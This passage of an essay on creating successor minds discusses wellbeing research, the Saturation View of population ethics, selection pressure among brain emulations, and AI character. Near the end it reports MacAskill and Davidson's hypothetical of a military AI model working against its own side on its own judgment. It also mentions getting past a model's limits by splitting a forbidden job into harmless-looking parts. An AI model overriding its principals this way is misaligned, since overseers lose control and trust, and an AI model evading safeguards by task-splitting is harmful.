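People's reports of their own morality are also a weak basis for a forecast, because happy people may think well of themselves. In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson studied 458 participants and separated the views of their morality that they shared with acquaintances from the views that only one side held. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self view reputation and shared perceptions*, people whom both they and others considered moral were more generous, but did not necessarily have higher wellbeing.

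Medical records offer a partial check on wellbeing. *Prospective associations between strengths of moral character and health* followed 1,209 employees of a large American company, using both insurance claims and questionnaires. Those who lived by high moral standards had 21–51% lower odds of depression. If 10% of the other employees became depressed, about 5–8% of the highly moral ones would. The links with self-reported mental health were much smaller.

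None of these studies assigned people a character at random, so they cannot show that being good makes people happy. Happiness might instead make people good, since people absorbed in their own troubles have less attention for the troubles of others. A third factor, such as a secure childhood, might produce both. Designers who give an artificial mind a good character might therefore be wrong to expect that it will also be happy.

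The results may also not carry over to a society where everyone is good. Sun suspects that moral people are happier partly because others like and respect them more. If this benefit depends on being better liked than one's neighbours, it would disappear when everyone is equally good. But if it comes from being treated kindly, everyone should gain, and the successors could be much happier than the human studies suggest. We cannot tell from those studies which explanation is right, because the moral people in them lived among people of every sort.

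### Noticing and worrying

Some ways of being moral seem harder on people than others. Goering and colleagues note that people with a strong moral identity are more prone to guilt and more sensitive to injustice. *The (Un)Happy Moralist?* (Taher, Goutallier and colleagues, 2025) compared moral identity with moral attentiveness, the habit of noticing and thinking about moral questions in everyday life. Among 149 Australian students, moral identity generally went with higher wellbeing, while moral attentiveness went with rumination (repeatedly going over distressing things) and with lower wellbeing on some measures.

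In a second study, 118 people who kept diaries for two weeks ruminated more on days when they were more attentive than usual. Both samples were small, and Taher and colleagues describe the work as exploratory, so the findings are tentative. They are still relevant because Berberich and Diepold wanted a virtuous machine to be attentive enough to notice, for example, that an old woman on a bus needs a seat. A planner would like minds that notice such needs and act on them without ruminating afterward.

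Benevolent successors may be able to have good lives. Rhoads and colleagues found that most of their groups of altruists reported less distress in emergencies than other people did. Perhaps people who stay calm find it easier to help. If so, the planner could reduce successors' anxiety without reducing their concern for others, though a mind that never regretted anything might stop learning from its mistakes.

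### Capacity for happiness

Some people in poor circumstances are more cheerful than others in good ones. Identical twins tend to be more alike in happiness than fraternal twins, which suggests that part of this difference is inherited. People also tend to return to their usual mood after good or bad events, although some misfortunes, such as long unemployment, can have lasting effects. Better surroundings alone might therefore do less for the successors than the planner hopes, and an emulation of a gloomy person might stay gloomy even in excellent conditions.

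Research on personality also suggests that cheerfulness and kindness are different traits. *Unique Associations Between Big Five Personality Aspects and Multiple Dimensions of Well-Being* (Sun, Kaufman and Smillie, 2017) surveyed 706 Americans and split each of the Big Five personality dimensions into two narrower aspects. Enthusiasm, a part of extraversion, and withdrawal, the anxious and easily discouraged part of neuroticism, were strongly linked to many kinds of wellbeing. Compassion was linked more specifically to good relationships, industriousness to accomplishment, and intellect to personal growth.

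A planner who selected people only for compassion could therefore expect good friendships but not much more enthusiasm than usual. Selecting for happiness as well would be fairly easy. Suppose the planner has found 100 equally good exemplars, whose average wellbeing is 1.0 standard deviation above the human average, as in the calculation above. If wellbeing follows a bell curve and the planner can measure it accurately, choosing the happiest ten raises the average to about 2.7. Choosing only the happiest person would raise it to about 3.4, but the planner would again be relying on one person who might have hidden faults. The gains would be smaller in practice because real measurements contain errors. They would also be smaller if the chosen people owed their happiness mainly to circumstances the planner can't copy, such as a happy marriage, rather than to their temperament.

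### What each account of wellbeing asks for

Benevolence contributes something to a good life on each of the three main accounts of wellbeing, but none of them makes it sufficient.

| Account | What benevolence contributes | Other traits the planner should add |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure in others' happiness, but also pain at their suffering | Enthusiasm, a high usual mood, calm, little rumination |
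| Desire fulfilment | Satisfaction when others do well, provided somebody wants something else | Desires of one's own that are attainable and do not conflict too much with other people's, patience, an ability to revise one's aims |
| Objective list | Friendship, and moral virtue if that is on the list | Curiosity, humour, creativity, persistence, love for particular people |

For a hedonist, emptiness is a problem only if it is unpleasant, so a hedonist could just raise every mind's usual mood. But a mind whose mood never fell might be slow to notice when something was wrong for itself or others, so even a hedonist has some reason to let moods vary.

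A desire theorist has to take emptiness more seriously. One easy solution is to give every mind a private wish it can always satisfy, such as a wish to count to ten. In the model, this would raise *s* above 0, and kindness would then multiply it. But few people would think these minds were flourishing. A desire theorist could reply that desires count for more when they shape a whole life, but would then need to explain why a very strong wish to count to ten would not be enough. These minds resemble the willing servants, whose satisfaction also depends on what their makers chose for them to want.

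Objective list theories deal with the counting minds more easily, because counting to ten is not much of an achievement. They also give the planner the most demanding list of traits. Some of these traits conflict with perfect benevolence, as Wolf's examples show, and others involve a risk of failure. A mind may spend years trying to prove a difficult theorem and not succeed. If achievement is worth having only when it is difficult, the planner cannot remove that risk, but calm and enthusiastic minds should find the failures easier to bear.

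A planner who does not know which account is correct could still choose enthusiasm, curiosity, close attachments and some personal ambitions, because all three accounts usually favour them. The drawback is that successors with these traits would sometimes put themselves or their friends first.

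## Are many kinds of mind better than many copies of the best one?

Suppose the planner has found a kind, curious, cheerful mind whose life would go better than that of any other mind the hardware could run. The reasons given so far for creating other minds as well are practical. Variety helps a society solve problems, and copies of one mind share its blind spots. A planner who could overcome these problems would still have to decide whether variety is worth having for its own sake.

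### Variety and Homogeneity

In a draft that Forethought published in April 2026, which grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, the philosopher William MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everybody has a very good life, the best lives are only modestly better than the worst, and hardly any two people are much alike. In Homogeneity, everybody is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives exactly the same life. MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

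Most population axiologies imply that Homogeneity is better, and MacAskill proves this from two principles that nearly all of them include. Under Pareto, if the same people exist in two worlds, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, whoever those people are.

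To illustrate the proof with invented figures, suppose Variety contains only a painter with a wellbeing of 90, a sailor at 95 and a mathematician at 100.

1. Raise the painter and the sailor to 100. By Pareto, the result is better than Variety.
2. Compare it with three copies of the mathematician, each at 100. Both worlds have three people at 100, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
3. The three copies are therefore better than Variety.

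When the number of minds is fixed, the total, average and critical-level views always agree, and here they favour the copies. Even an egalitarian has to favour the copies, as MacAskill notes in a summary for Forethought, because they are perfectly equal. On all these views, a planner with limited hardware should find the life that produces the most value per unit of hardware and run it as often as possible. Even if several kinds of mind tied for best, the planner would have no reason to run more than one kind.

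The proof assumes that the copies could be as well off as the original. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts this, because the best-off person in Variety has friends who are unlike her, and in Homogeneity those friends would have to be fakes. This should trouble anyone who thinks a good life needs real friendship, though a simple hedonist would not mind a convincing fake. Another reader suggests that the planner could copy a whole community, or an improved Earth, and finds this much less disturbing. The people in each copy could then have real friends, but the planner would still have to decide whether the thousandth identical Earth is worth as much as the first.

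### Running Alice's life again

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, uses a thought experiment that removes the social complications. Alice, Bob and some other 21-year-olds are dying of a disease that has left their brains intact, and there is just enough time to scan them. We can run the rest of Alice's life *N* times, or run the lives of *N* different people once each. In either case, we can run the lives all at once or one after another. Each emulation has its own rich simulated world, knows nothing of the others and has no effect on anyone outside. Every copy of Alice receives the same random inputs, so all her lives are identical, including every thought. Everybody's life would be equally good.

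Kent sees no reason to care about the timing, provided no catastrophe interrupts a long series. Choosing between *N* runs of Alice's life and one run each of *N* different lives is harder. If each life has a value of *V*, both options are worth *N* × *V*, and copying Alice is cheaper because it needs only one scan. Kent describes two intuitions that conflict with valuing the options equally. Replication inferiority is the view that running Alice's life *N* times is less valuable than running *N* different lives. Replication futility is the stronger view that running Alice's life *N* times is no more valuable than running it once.

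If a single life is worth 1 and *N* is ten, simple addition gives Alice's ten lives a value of 10, while replication futility gives them a value of 1. Replication inferiority allows values in between, such as about 6.5 if each repetition is worth 10% less than the one before.

One argument for replication futility is that two identical runs may not be two experiences. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it is hard to say where one run ends and another begins. Kent asks whether we could divide every wire in a single computer and count the result as several computers. But the same argument would apply to suffering, and hardly anyone would say that running a tortured life a second time does no further harm.

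Replication inferiority is easier to accept but harder to explain. Kent finds a universe with a billion identical Alices less good than one with a billion different people. Boredom can't explain this the way it explains why we value an eleventh orange less than the first, because nobody outside meets the Alices and no copy remembers another. Kent adds that it may be unfair to give Alice *N* lives and Bob none. That is a good reason to run Bob's life, but it has nothing to do with variety, since it would apply even if Bob were exactly like Alice. It also gives the planner no reason to vary designed minds, because no one already has a claim to be created.

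Some goods may lose less value than others when repeated. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, a forum post, suggests that eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, is about twice as good as eating it once. But a musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes it again seems to have lost something. A commenter on the post asks whether we should rescue 10 different people or 11 identical ones. The 11 could argue that there is one more of them. That would be a strong case, but only because they already exist, and identical people whom the planner never creates cannot make it.

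Real copies would differ slightly, and Kent argues that this should barely affect their value. Suppose a glitch in one of Alice's lives briefly changes the shade of a single pixel in her visual field. It would be absurd if that turned a worthless repetition into a life of full value. So anyone who values exact copies less must reduce the value of near-copies by almost as much. Otherwise, an AI told to create as many valuable lives as possible would fill the universe with trivial variations on the life that was easiest to run.

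We therefore need some measure of the distance between lives. Kent warns that people could misuse such a measure to argue that the lives of a group they dislike are too similar to matter much. He suggests treating any two humans alive today as infinitely far apart. This is a sensible precaution, but we would still not know how far apart two successors would be.

### How the Saturation View works

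MacAskill's proposed axiology, the Saturation View, relies on a measure of this kind. It can apply to whole lives, but he prefers to apply it to experiences. Each experience has a type, which depends on qualities such as whether it involves joy or awe, how complex it is and what it is about, but not on how good it is. Similar types are close together on an imaginary map.

MacAskill compares the map to a colour wheel with lights shining on it. A good experience brightens its own spot and the area around it. Each further experience of a similar type adds less brightness, and no spot can exceed a maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness of the map, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

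The idea that the value of an extra life may depend on which other lives exist predates MacAskill's work, and Chappell defends a general version of it in *Value Holism*. MacAskill adds a formal way to take the similarity between lives into account. On his view, a second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first. He contrasts this with the view that exact copies are one person, so that a second copy adds nothing, while a copy with a slightly different background colour adds the full value of a life. Kent's glitch is a good reason to reject this second view.

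MacAskill illustrates his own view with a map of nine cells, arranged three by three. The central cell is for barely good lives, with a wellbeing below 0.01, and these brighten only that cell. The other eight cells are for types with more wellbeing. A life of one of these types spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A type in a corner therefore reaches four cells, and a type in the middle of a side reaches six. If a cell receives *x* units of wellbeing, its brightness is

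*x* / (*x* + 1)

Suppose that all the minds belong to one type in the middle of a side and have a total wellbeing of *W*. Each of the six cells they reach receives *W*/6, so the value of the world is

6 × (*W*/6) / (*W*/6 + 1) = 6*W* / (*W* + 6)

This is always below 6. If the minds include all eight outer types, they reach all nine cells, so the value can approach 9.

| Total wellbeing | Value with one repeated type | Value with eight types in equal shares |
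|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| 60,000 | 5.999 | 8.998 |

Variety hardly matters in the first row, because every cell is still dim. But it soon matters more than any amount of extra happiness. Eight types with a total wellbeing of only 20 have a value of 6.04, more than any number of ecstatic copies of one type could have. MacAskill intends this as a toy example. He thinks a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each mind brightening only a tiny part of it.

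### What the view gives up

The Saturation View is compatible with the first step of the proof about Homogeneity. The painter and the sailor become happier without becoming more alike, so the world improves. The view is incompatible with the second step, because on this view three different people at 100 are better than three copies of one person at 100. Anonymity therefore holds only between worlds that contain the same types.

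The Saturation View can also violate the Pareto principle when people would be better off if they were more alike. Suppose the painter and the sailor would both be slightly happier as mathematicians. The view can imply that the world is better if they keep painting and sailing, even though this is worse for them and better for nobody.

In return, the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill starts with a world that has 10⁴⁹ people of each outer type, all with a wellbeing of 10. Its value is extremely close to 9. A world with only barely good lives has a value below 1, however many people live in it, because such lives can brighten only the central cell.

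The Saturation View also blocks the Mere Addition Paradox, a famous argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. We begin with a population of excellent lives, make everyone slightly happier, and add a huge number of barely good lives. We then give everyone the same low wellbeing, slightly above the previous average. Both changes look like improvements, but they leave us with an enormous population of barely good lives. On the Saturation View, the second change is not an improvement, because it eliminates the excellent types of life.

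However, the nine-cell version has the awkward feature that a tiny loss to each person can cut the maximum possible value from 9 to 1. This happens in the argument where the population becomes a hundred times larger and each life 0.1% worse at every step. Each step slightly improves the world until wellbeing drops below 0.01, when the maximum falls. The full theory can avoid this sudden fall by letting the area that a mind brightens shrink gradually as its wellbeing declines.

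The view also assumes that barely good lives cover only a small part of the map. This is plausible for single experiences, since there may be no such thing as a barely good creative insight. It is much less plausible for whole lives, because a life can contain great joy and great pain that almost cancel out. A commenter on MacAskill's summary for Forethought argues that a vast population of such lives could be as varied as we like, and could therefore be better than a smaller population of wonderful lives. MacAskill accepts that the version based on experiences leads to this result but does not find it repugnant, though the people who would have to live through the pain might disagree.

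### Does anyone benefit from the variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, he argues that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's life better. He cites Nick Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in rather than how interesting it is to look at.

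MacAskill gives two answers in his replies for Forethought. First, the value of variety belongs to the world as a whole, and if we rule out values of that kind, we must also deny that art or the natural environment has any value apart from its benefits to someone. Second, most of us would prefer a long life with many kinds of wonderful experiences to one that endlessly repeated its single best moment, even if we could never get bored. Some moments of the varied life would be less good than they could have been, but we don't think this makes the whole life worse. MacAskill suggests thinking of all people's lives in the same way, as parts of one life.

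The first answer is fair, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that a painting has value when nobody will ever see it. The second depends on a controversial comparison between a varied life and a varied population. A person who chooses a varied life gets to live all of it, but if the planner gives a sailor a worse life for the sake of variety, other people's different lives do not compensate the sailor. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* discusses another axiology that can rank a world as better even though everyone in it is worse off, and treats this as a decisive drawback.

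Thornley's objection is less serious for the planner because of the non-identity problem. Creating a painter and a sailor instead of two more mathematicians does not make the painter or the sailor worse off. The objection applies in full only when the planner could create the same minds with happier but more similar lives.

Our preference for variety may also be a mistake. In ordinary life, variety prevents boredom and helps people learn, and we may go on valuing it in imaginary cases where it does neither. MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight better than anything humans have experienced, which never happens because the same resources are used for a slightly better one. He regards this as a tremendous loss. A commenter on his Forethought replies suggests that this feeling could come from the same habit. The commenter would choose the better experience every time, as long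 as they could not remember having had it before.

MacAskill also points out that the first person to reach the South Pole achieved more than the thousandth, and that replicas of Michelangelo's *David* are worth less than the original. But the first explorer's achievement was special partly because nobody knew how to get there, and a copy who knew nothing about the first journey would find it just as hard. These examples show that we value originality, but they are not strong evidence that a duplicate mind's happiness matters less.

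Even if Thornley is right, a planner who is unsure which lives are best has another reason to create several kinds of mind, much as an investor buys shares in several companies. The planner would then want different kinds only until it knew which lives were best.

### The lives of Egyptians and mice

On the Saturation View, unlike the total view, lives that our choice does not affect can change which option is better. If enough people in ancient Egypt had lives like the ones a planner is considering, creating more such lives now would be worth less. Critics find it odd that a planner might need to study Egyptology or the happiness of distant aliens.

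MacAskill replies that only similar experiences reduce the value of a new one, so most Egyptians and aliens would be irrelevant. He adds that if somebody had already run trillions of replicas of an Egyptian society, it would seem natural to prefer something new. This is persuasive about replicas of a society but less so about one happy child, whose joy would count for less because other children had once been happy in the same way.

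There may also be a great many similar lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds (2020)* estimates the size of the population that our choices do not affect. It counts only mammals that lived after the extinction of the dinosaurs, and gives less weight to those with fewer cortical neurons or shorter lives. The result is still more than a thousand times the present human population. If a mouse's enjoyment of warmth and food is much like ours, experiences of that kind may already be fairly common.

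MacAskill's main protection against such results is to assume that saturation is slow. In one of his examples, a type needs about 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to its maximum. The Egyptians and the mice would then hardly matter, but variety would hardly matter to the planner either. If we stretch the curve *x* / (*x* + 1) so that it reaches its halfway point at 10³⁶ copies, a billion copies lose only about one part in 10²⁷ of their value through repetition. The planner should then copy the best mind a billion times, unless other minds are almost exactly as good.

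Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, describe a similar difficulty for older views on which extra lives add less value as the population grows. They assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future, and that adding someone whose life is excellent by today's standards never makes the world worse. In the published version, *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024), they conclude that these assumptions make two leading views "nearly totalist". They did not test the Saturation View, but its supporters also have to choose between keeping the usual verdicts about ordinary populations and strongly preferring variety among a billion minds.

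If the universe is infinite and sufficiently varied, every type of experience may already have occurred infinitely often. One objection, from a reader of MacAskill's Forethought replies, is that nothing we do could then add value. In his draft, MacAskill accepts this for the simplest version of the view and admits that we may live in such a universe. He leans towards a version that uses infinitesimal numbers, in which an extra happy life makes a fully bright world very slightly better. The total view also has trouble with infinity, since adding a happy life to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged.

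### Variety in suffering

If variety makes good worlds better, it may also make bad worlds worse. MacAskill compares a hell in which everybody suffers a different torture with one in which everybody is a copy of the first hell's worst-off victim. He has a weak intuition that the varied hell is worse, but many people would prefer it because it contains less suffering. He suggests that people who value variety could treat all bad experiences as a single type, so that variety would count only among good ones.

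A more serious problem is that suffering can saturate too. On the nine-cell map, suppose torment of one corner type has already reached 999 units in each of its four cells. Adding another 4,000 units raises this to 1,999 in each cell and lowers the value of the world by only 0.002. If the world contains nothing good, a single life with a wellbeing of 0.009 adds about 0.0089. Creating that one barely good life together with all the extra torment would therefore be an improvement.

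MacAskill considers problems of this kind the strongest argument against his view. If value saturated slowly, they would still arise, but only in worlds with astronomical amounts of suffering. He could instead let suffering add up without limit while goodness saturates. Then enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any paradise, and a tiny risk of such an outcome could dominate every decision. He argues that any theory that maximizes expected value must either let tiny risks dominate in this way or do something like giving little weight to further suffering once enough similar suffering exists. A planner who is unsure could at least refuse to give anyone's torment little weight on the grounds that others have already suffered in the same way.

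### Who draws the map?

Somebody has to decide which experiences are similar, and MacAskill does not claim there is an independent fact about this. He treats the map as a mathematical structure that we may adjust until it gives acceptable results. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theory built this way will reflect what its makers already believe. It prefers John Stuart Mill's view that people discover what is worth wanting by trying different ways of living, so nobody can draw the map in advance.

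This is a good criticism of any planner who treats their map of possible futures as finished. But Cosmos Institute also judges possible futures, since it holds that some are much better than others and that a future of varied lives is better than one of copies. Mill's argument supports variety only while there is something left to discover.

The map's level of detail may matter as much as its shape. One reader of Forethought's newsletter imagines a single life that includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art. On a coarse map, copies of this life would cover most of what matters, and a monoculture would be nearly as good as Variety. On a very detailed map, monks who each paint only one kind of picture would each add something new, as long as their kinds differed. The reader worries that we would then be collecting permutations rather than valuing better lives.

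Another reader has an identical twin with a very similar life and asks whether this reduces his moral worth. MacAskill does not want the view to favour existing people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones. This is a major reason he applies it to experiences rather than whole lives. Doing so helps, but the view would presumably still favour a person with very unusual experiences.

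### Applying the views to the planner's options

Suppose the planner can run a billion minds in one of three ways. The figures are invented. It could copy one exemplar a billion times, and each copy would have a wellbeing of 90. It could make a million copies of each of 1,000 ordinary people, each with a wellbeing of 70. Or it could design 100 different characters and make ten million copies of each, each with a wellbeing of 80.

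The total and average views both favour the exemplar, but the total view would favour the designed mix if the exemplar's mind needed twice as much hardware as the others.

For the Saturation View, let us assume for now that each character is one type, that the types are too far apart to brighten one another, and that all minds need the same hardware. Let *W* be the total wellbeing, *m* the number of types, and *h* the amount of wellbeing that takes a type halfway to its maximum value. If the types have equal shares, the value of the population is

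*W* / (1 + *W* / (*m* × *h*))

| View | Exemplar | Representative sample | Designed mix | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 90 billion | 70 billion | 80 billion | Exemplar |
| Average | 90 | 70 | 80 | Exemplar |
| Saturation, *h* = 10³⁶ | 90 billion | 70 billion | 80 billion | Exemplar |
| Saturation, *h* = 100 billion | 47 billion | 70 billion | 79 billion | Designed mix |
| Saturation, *h* = 1 billion | 1 billion | 65 billion | 44 billion | Representative sample |

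Any of the three options can come out best on the Saturation View, depending on a number that nobody knows how to find.

The assumption that each character is one type is also doubtful, because different characters need not have different experiences. A thousand different characters who did the same work and watched the same films could have very similar lives. Copies of one character could also have different lives. Alice's copies had identical lives only because Kent gave them identical surroundings, but the planner's copies could become surgeons, sailors and composers. If the copies' experiences were different enough to count as 1,000 types, the exemplar's value in the last row would rise from 1 billion to about 83 billion, the highest of the three.

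A planner who accepts the Saturation View should therefore care first about varied lives, and about varied minds only where varied lives require them. Sometimes they do, since a timid woman and a bold one experience the same storm differently, and a mind with no ear for music will get little from a fugue however many concerts it attends.

Copies of humans, whether exemplars or ordinary people, might also leave most of the range of possible minds unexplored. MacAskill's replies suggest that even a joyful and very diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were human in origin. Designed minds with unfamiliar senses and emotions could explore more of that range. But the planner would know least about whether those lives were good, so it would be safer to start with very few.

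The successors might reduce the variety, because if each of them looks for the best possible life, they may all end up with much the same one. MacAskill suggests that beings who valued variety could agree to live differently, as people agree to pay for a public park. A billion copies of a generous woman might be quite good at keeping such an agreement, but they would first have to care about variety for its own sake, which the original woman may never have thought about.

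## Would the chosen traits last?

A planner chooses only the first population. Some minds will then copy themselves, or be copied by their owners, more often than others, and their traits will become more common. This is called selection pressure. Takers spread this way at the expense of helpers, but a trait can also spread without hurting anybody, for example if minds with the trait are more willing to have copies.

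### A one per cent advantage

Suppose 1% of the minds have a trait that leads to 1% more copies per round, while the hardware runs a fixed number of minds. The ratio of minds with the trait to minds without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 1% each round. For the trait to reach 99% of the population, the ratio must rise to 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times its starting value. The number of rounds this takes is

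ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 924

If the minds copy once a day, that is about two and a half years.

| Extra copies per round | Rounds from 1% to 99% | Copying daily | Copying every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 25 years | 230,000 years |
| 1% | 924 | 2.5 years | 23,000 years |
| 10% | 96 | 3 months | 2,400 years |

The last column is roughly the pace of human generations, and it helps explain why inherited temperament has changed so little in recorded history.

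The change is easy to miss at first because the trait's share rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point in the first round. The share takes eight months to reach 10%, then another 15 months to reach 90%. Even a trait that begins in one mind out of a billion reaches half the population in less than six years.

The calculation assumes that copies inherit the trait exactly, which is more reasonable for software than for children. It also assumes that the advantage stays the same. That is less certain, since some traits help only while they are rare.

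Selection pressure can favour good traits. If hospitals rent digital nurses and patients prefer kind ones, the kind ones will be copied more often. The traits at risk are those that take time or resources and mainly benefit people other than the paying customer, such as generosity to strangers, or that benefit only the mind itself, such as a love of music.

### An economy of emulations

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecasts how selection would affect emulations, which he calls ems. He assumes cheap emulations, competitive markets and light regulation. An employer could then train one emulation and copy it a million times, so wages would fall until they covered little more than the cost of the hardware. Hanson thinks 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs and 1,000 useful small alterations to their minds would be enough for this to happen.

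Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, reports that a clan might have billions or even trillions of members.

These emulations would work perhaps 12 hours of every day they experienced. Most would be temporary copies that start work in the morning and end or retire by the evening, often after a single hour-long task. This would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Someone who regarded ending a copy as death would refuse such work, so an employer would hire someone who thought of it as choosing not to remember an afternoon. Hanson expects most emulations to take the second view.

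He does not expect the emulations to be miserable or unpleasant. They would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, without hunger or sickness. He thinks productive people tend to be conscientious, agreeable and calm, so he expects the emulations to be too. A planner might have chosen several of these traits anyway.

In Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that such strong selection would go much further. Employers would copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and never complain. Hanson's predictions about friendship and politics, based on ordinary humans, would then be mostly wrong. Caplan also doubts that emulations would be so comfortable. Employers could threaten them with pain, and as slaves they could not leave the way free workers would.

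How robot-like the first emulations would be depends on how strongly docility correlates with productivity. If productivity follows a bell curve, the most productive 1,000 of eight billion people would be more than five standard deviations above average. But if the correlation with docility were 0.2 (an invented figure), they would be only about one standard deviation more docile than average. Caplan's prediction is therefore more convincing for emulations produced after many rounds of copying than for the first ones.

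Those rounds could pass quickly. Hanson expects emulations typically to run at about 1,000 times human speed. If they copied themselves once for every day they experienced, the 924 rounds would take about 22 hours. He also expects minds to grow inflexible and retire within a few centuries of experience, or a few months of calendar time.

His estimate that the economy would double every month is harder to believe. Caplan points to bottlenecks such as zoning rules and scarce resources, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Slower growth would give humans more time to react, but it would not stop selection, because one kind of mind can replace another even when the total number of minds stays the same.

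### What emulations might value

Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, draws on Hanson's forecast to list ways in which emulations' values might differ from ours. Several of them concern benevolence:

| Circumstance | Possible effect on values |
|---|---|
| No need to farm animals or test drugs on them | More concern for animals |
| Few emulations have children | More compassion for others |
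| Emulations suffer little themselves | Less concern about others' suffering |
| Long hours and low pay | Less money for altruism |
| Many copies are short-lived | Clans, rather than individuals, count morally |
| Near-subsistence incomes | More self-sacrifice and acceptance of hierarchy, less tolerance |

Oesterheld warns that such arguments should shift probabilities by "single percentage points at most". He is partly trying to predict the values of civilisations elsewhere, which is even harder than predicting ours. He also expects more regulation than Hanson does.

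The caution is justified because most of the list relies on how circumstances affect people today, and nobody knows whether emulations would respond the same way. The effects also conflict, so we cannot use them to predict whether emulations would be more or less benevolent than humans. We can more easily predict that emulations would accept long hours and short-lived copies, because minds that refused would be copied less, whatever their reasons for refusing.

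Children might adapt to digital life more easily than adults, but Oesterheld notes that copying them could favour ruthless countries and the children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely than other children to be psychopathic.

### Losing what makes life good

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a more extreme result of competition. According to Shulman's summary in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Bostrom warned that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future.

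Humans evolved these traits in circumstances where they helped, or at least did little harm. Under Hanson's conditions, a mind that listens to music for an hour pays rent on its hardware for that hour and earns nothing. If minds spend everything they earn on copies, a mind that works 13 hours a day instead of 12 can buy about 8% more of them, and minds like it would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 115 rounds of copying.

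Some leisure would survive, because the working day would stop growing once tired minds made too many mistakes. Jokes might survive too, if teams that laugh together work better. But each pleasure would last only as long as it helped the work more than it hindered it.

Consciousness is a harder case. If a mind could do the same work without experiencing anything, and needed less hardware, competition would favour it, and its customers might never notice the difference. Nobody knows whether such a mind is possible. Hanson, replying to a reader's comment on Caplan's Econlib review, says we don't know of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that anyone could remove while leaving the rest working. That gives emulations some protection against losing consciousness, at least early on, but it gives much less to designed minds, whose makers did not start from a conscious brain.

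A population might also come to enjoy a life that we would pity. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of a later book by Bostrom, reports that AI minds might live much like slaves and that selection might favour those that like living that way. This would produce a population of willing servants that no designer intended.

### Copies that act as one body

Shulman expects selection to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The owner of an emulation could save its state when it was most alert, start a fresh copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. A member of a superorganism would accept this, but a self-concerned emulation would try to escape. Shulman thinks the method could multiply productivity several times on jobs that take less than an hour.

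Superorganisms could also experiment on themselves by teaching thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the best and deleting the rest. Members could accept this without being unusually kind. Some people already think psychological similarity is what matters in survival, and they might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Even somebody who cared only about her own future copies would want them to care about one another, because she would care about them all.

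A planner might welcome superorganisms because they could keep their values stable. Experience tends to change people, but a copy that works only briefly before a fresh one replaces it has little time to change. A billion such copies could keep the original's character indefinitely.

Superorganisms could also be very dangerous. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by attacking first but certain to lose 90% of its own population in return. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might regard it as routine, since it could soon replace the lost members.

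Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Firms and teams maintain them better than nations do, because people who adapt to different conditions tend to develop different values. Repeatedly resetting copies to one saved mind would also erase much of what they had learned, and a mind that is fairly good at every job may do each one worse than a specialist. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of coordination with less effort.

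This is a strong objection to the idea that one superorganism would take over the world just by being efficient. It is weaker for armies and police forces, where a government may value loyalty over innovation. Even Overcoming Bias accepts that workers copied from the same trained emulation would coordinate somewhat more easily.

### Can designers' choices survive the market?

Designed minds face selection by customers as well as by copying. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that the character companies give their AI systems will have large effects on society. They write mainly about systems that work for humans before AI becomes superintelligent, but they also think one generation of AI will help develop the next, so early choices could affect successors.

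The main objection they consider is that competition will undo these choices. Companies may have to build systems with whatever character customers, voters and armies want, such as very helpful, flattering systems that rarely refuse an order, and may also let customers choose the character themselves. Users can then override any remaining traits through instructions, further training or tricks, such as dividing a forbidden job into innocent-looking parts.

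One of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios shows how an exemplary character could be the first to be replaced. A company trains a model to be honest, morally humble and concerned for the greater good, and the military uses it widely. During one disputed mission, the model has good reason to think the cause is wrong, so it works against its own side. The president blames the company for supplying a dangerous tool that has its own politics, and the military switches to a rival's model that does what it is told.

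MacAskill and Davidson accept that competition matters but think it leaves designers much freedom. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have noticeably different characters, and all of them have found users. Only a few companies may lead the field at the crucial time, and AI could advance too fast for small differences in profit to matter. Users also often do not know exactly what they want, so somebody who asks an AI how to decide whom to vote for might be happy with many kinds of answer.

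Some improvements would also cost companies very little. Constitutional crises are rare, so a company would lose few customers by training its systems to refuse to help with a coup.

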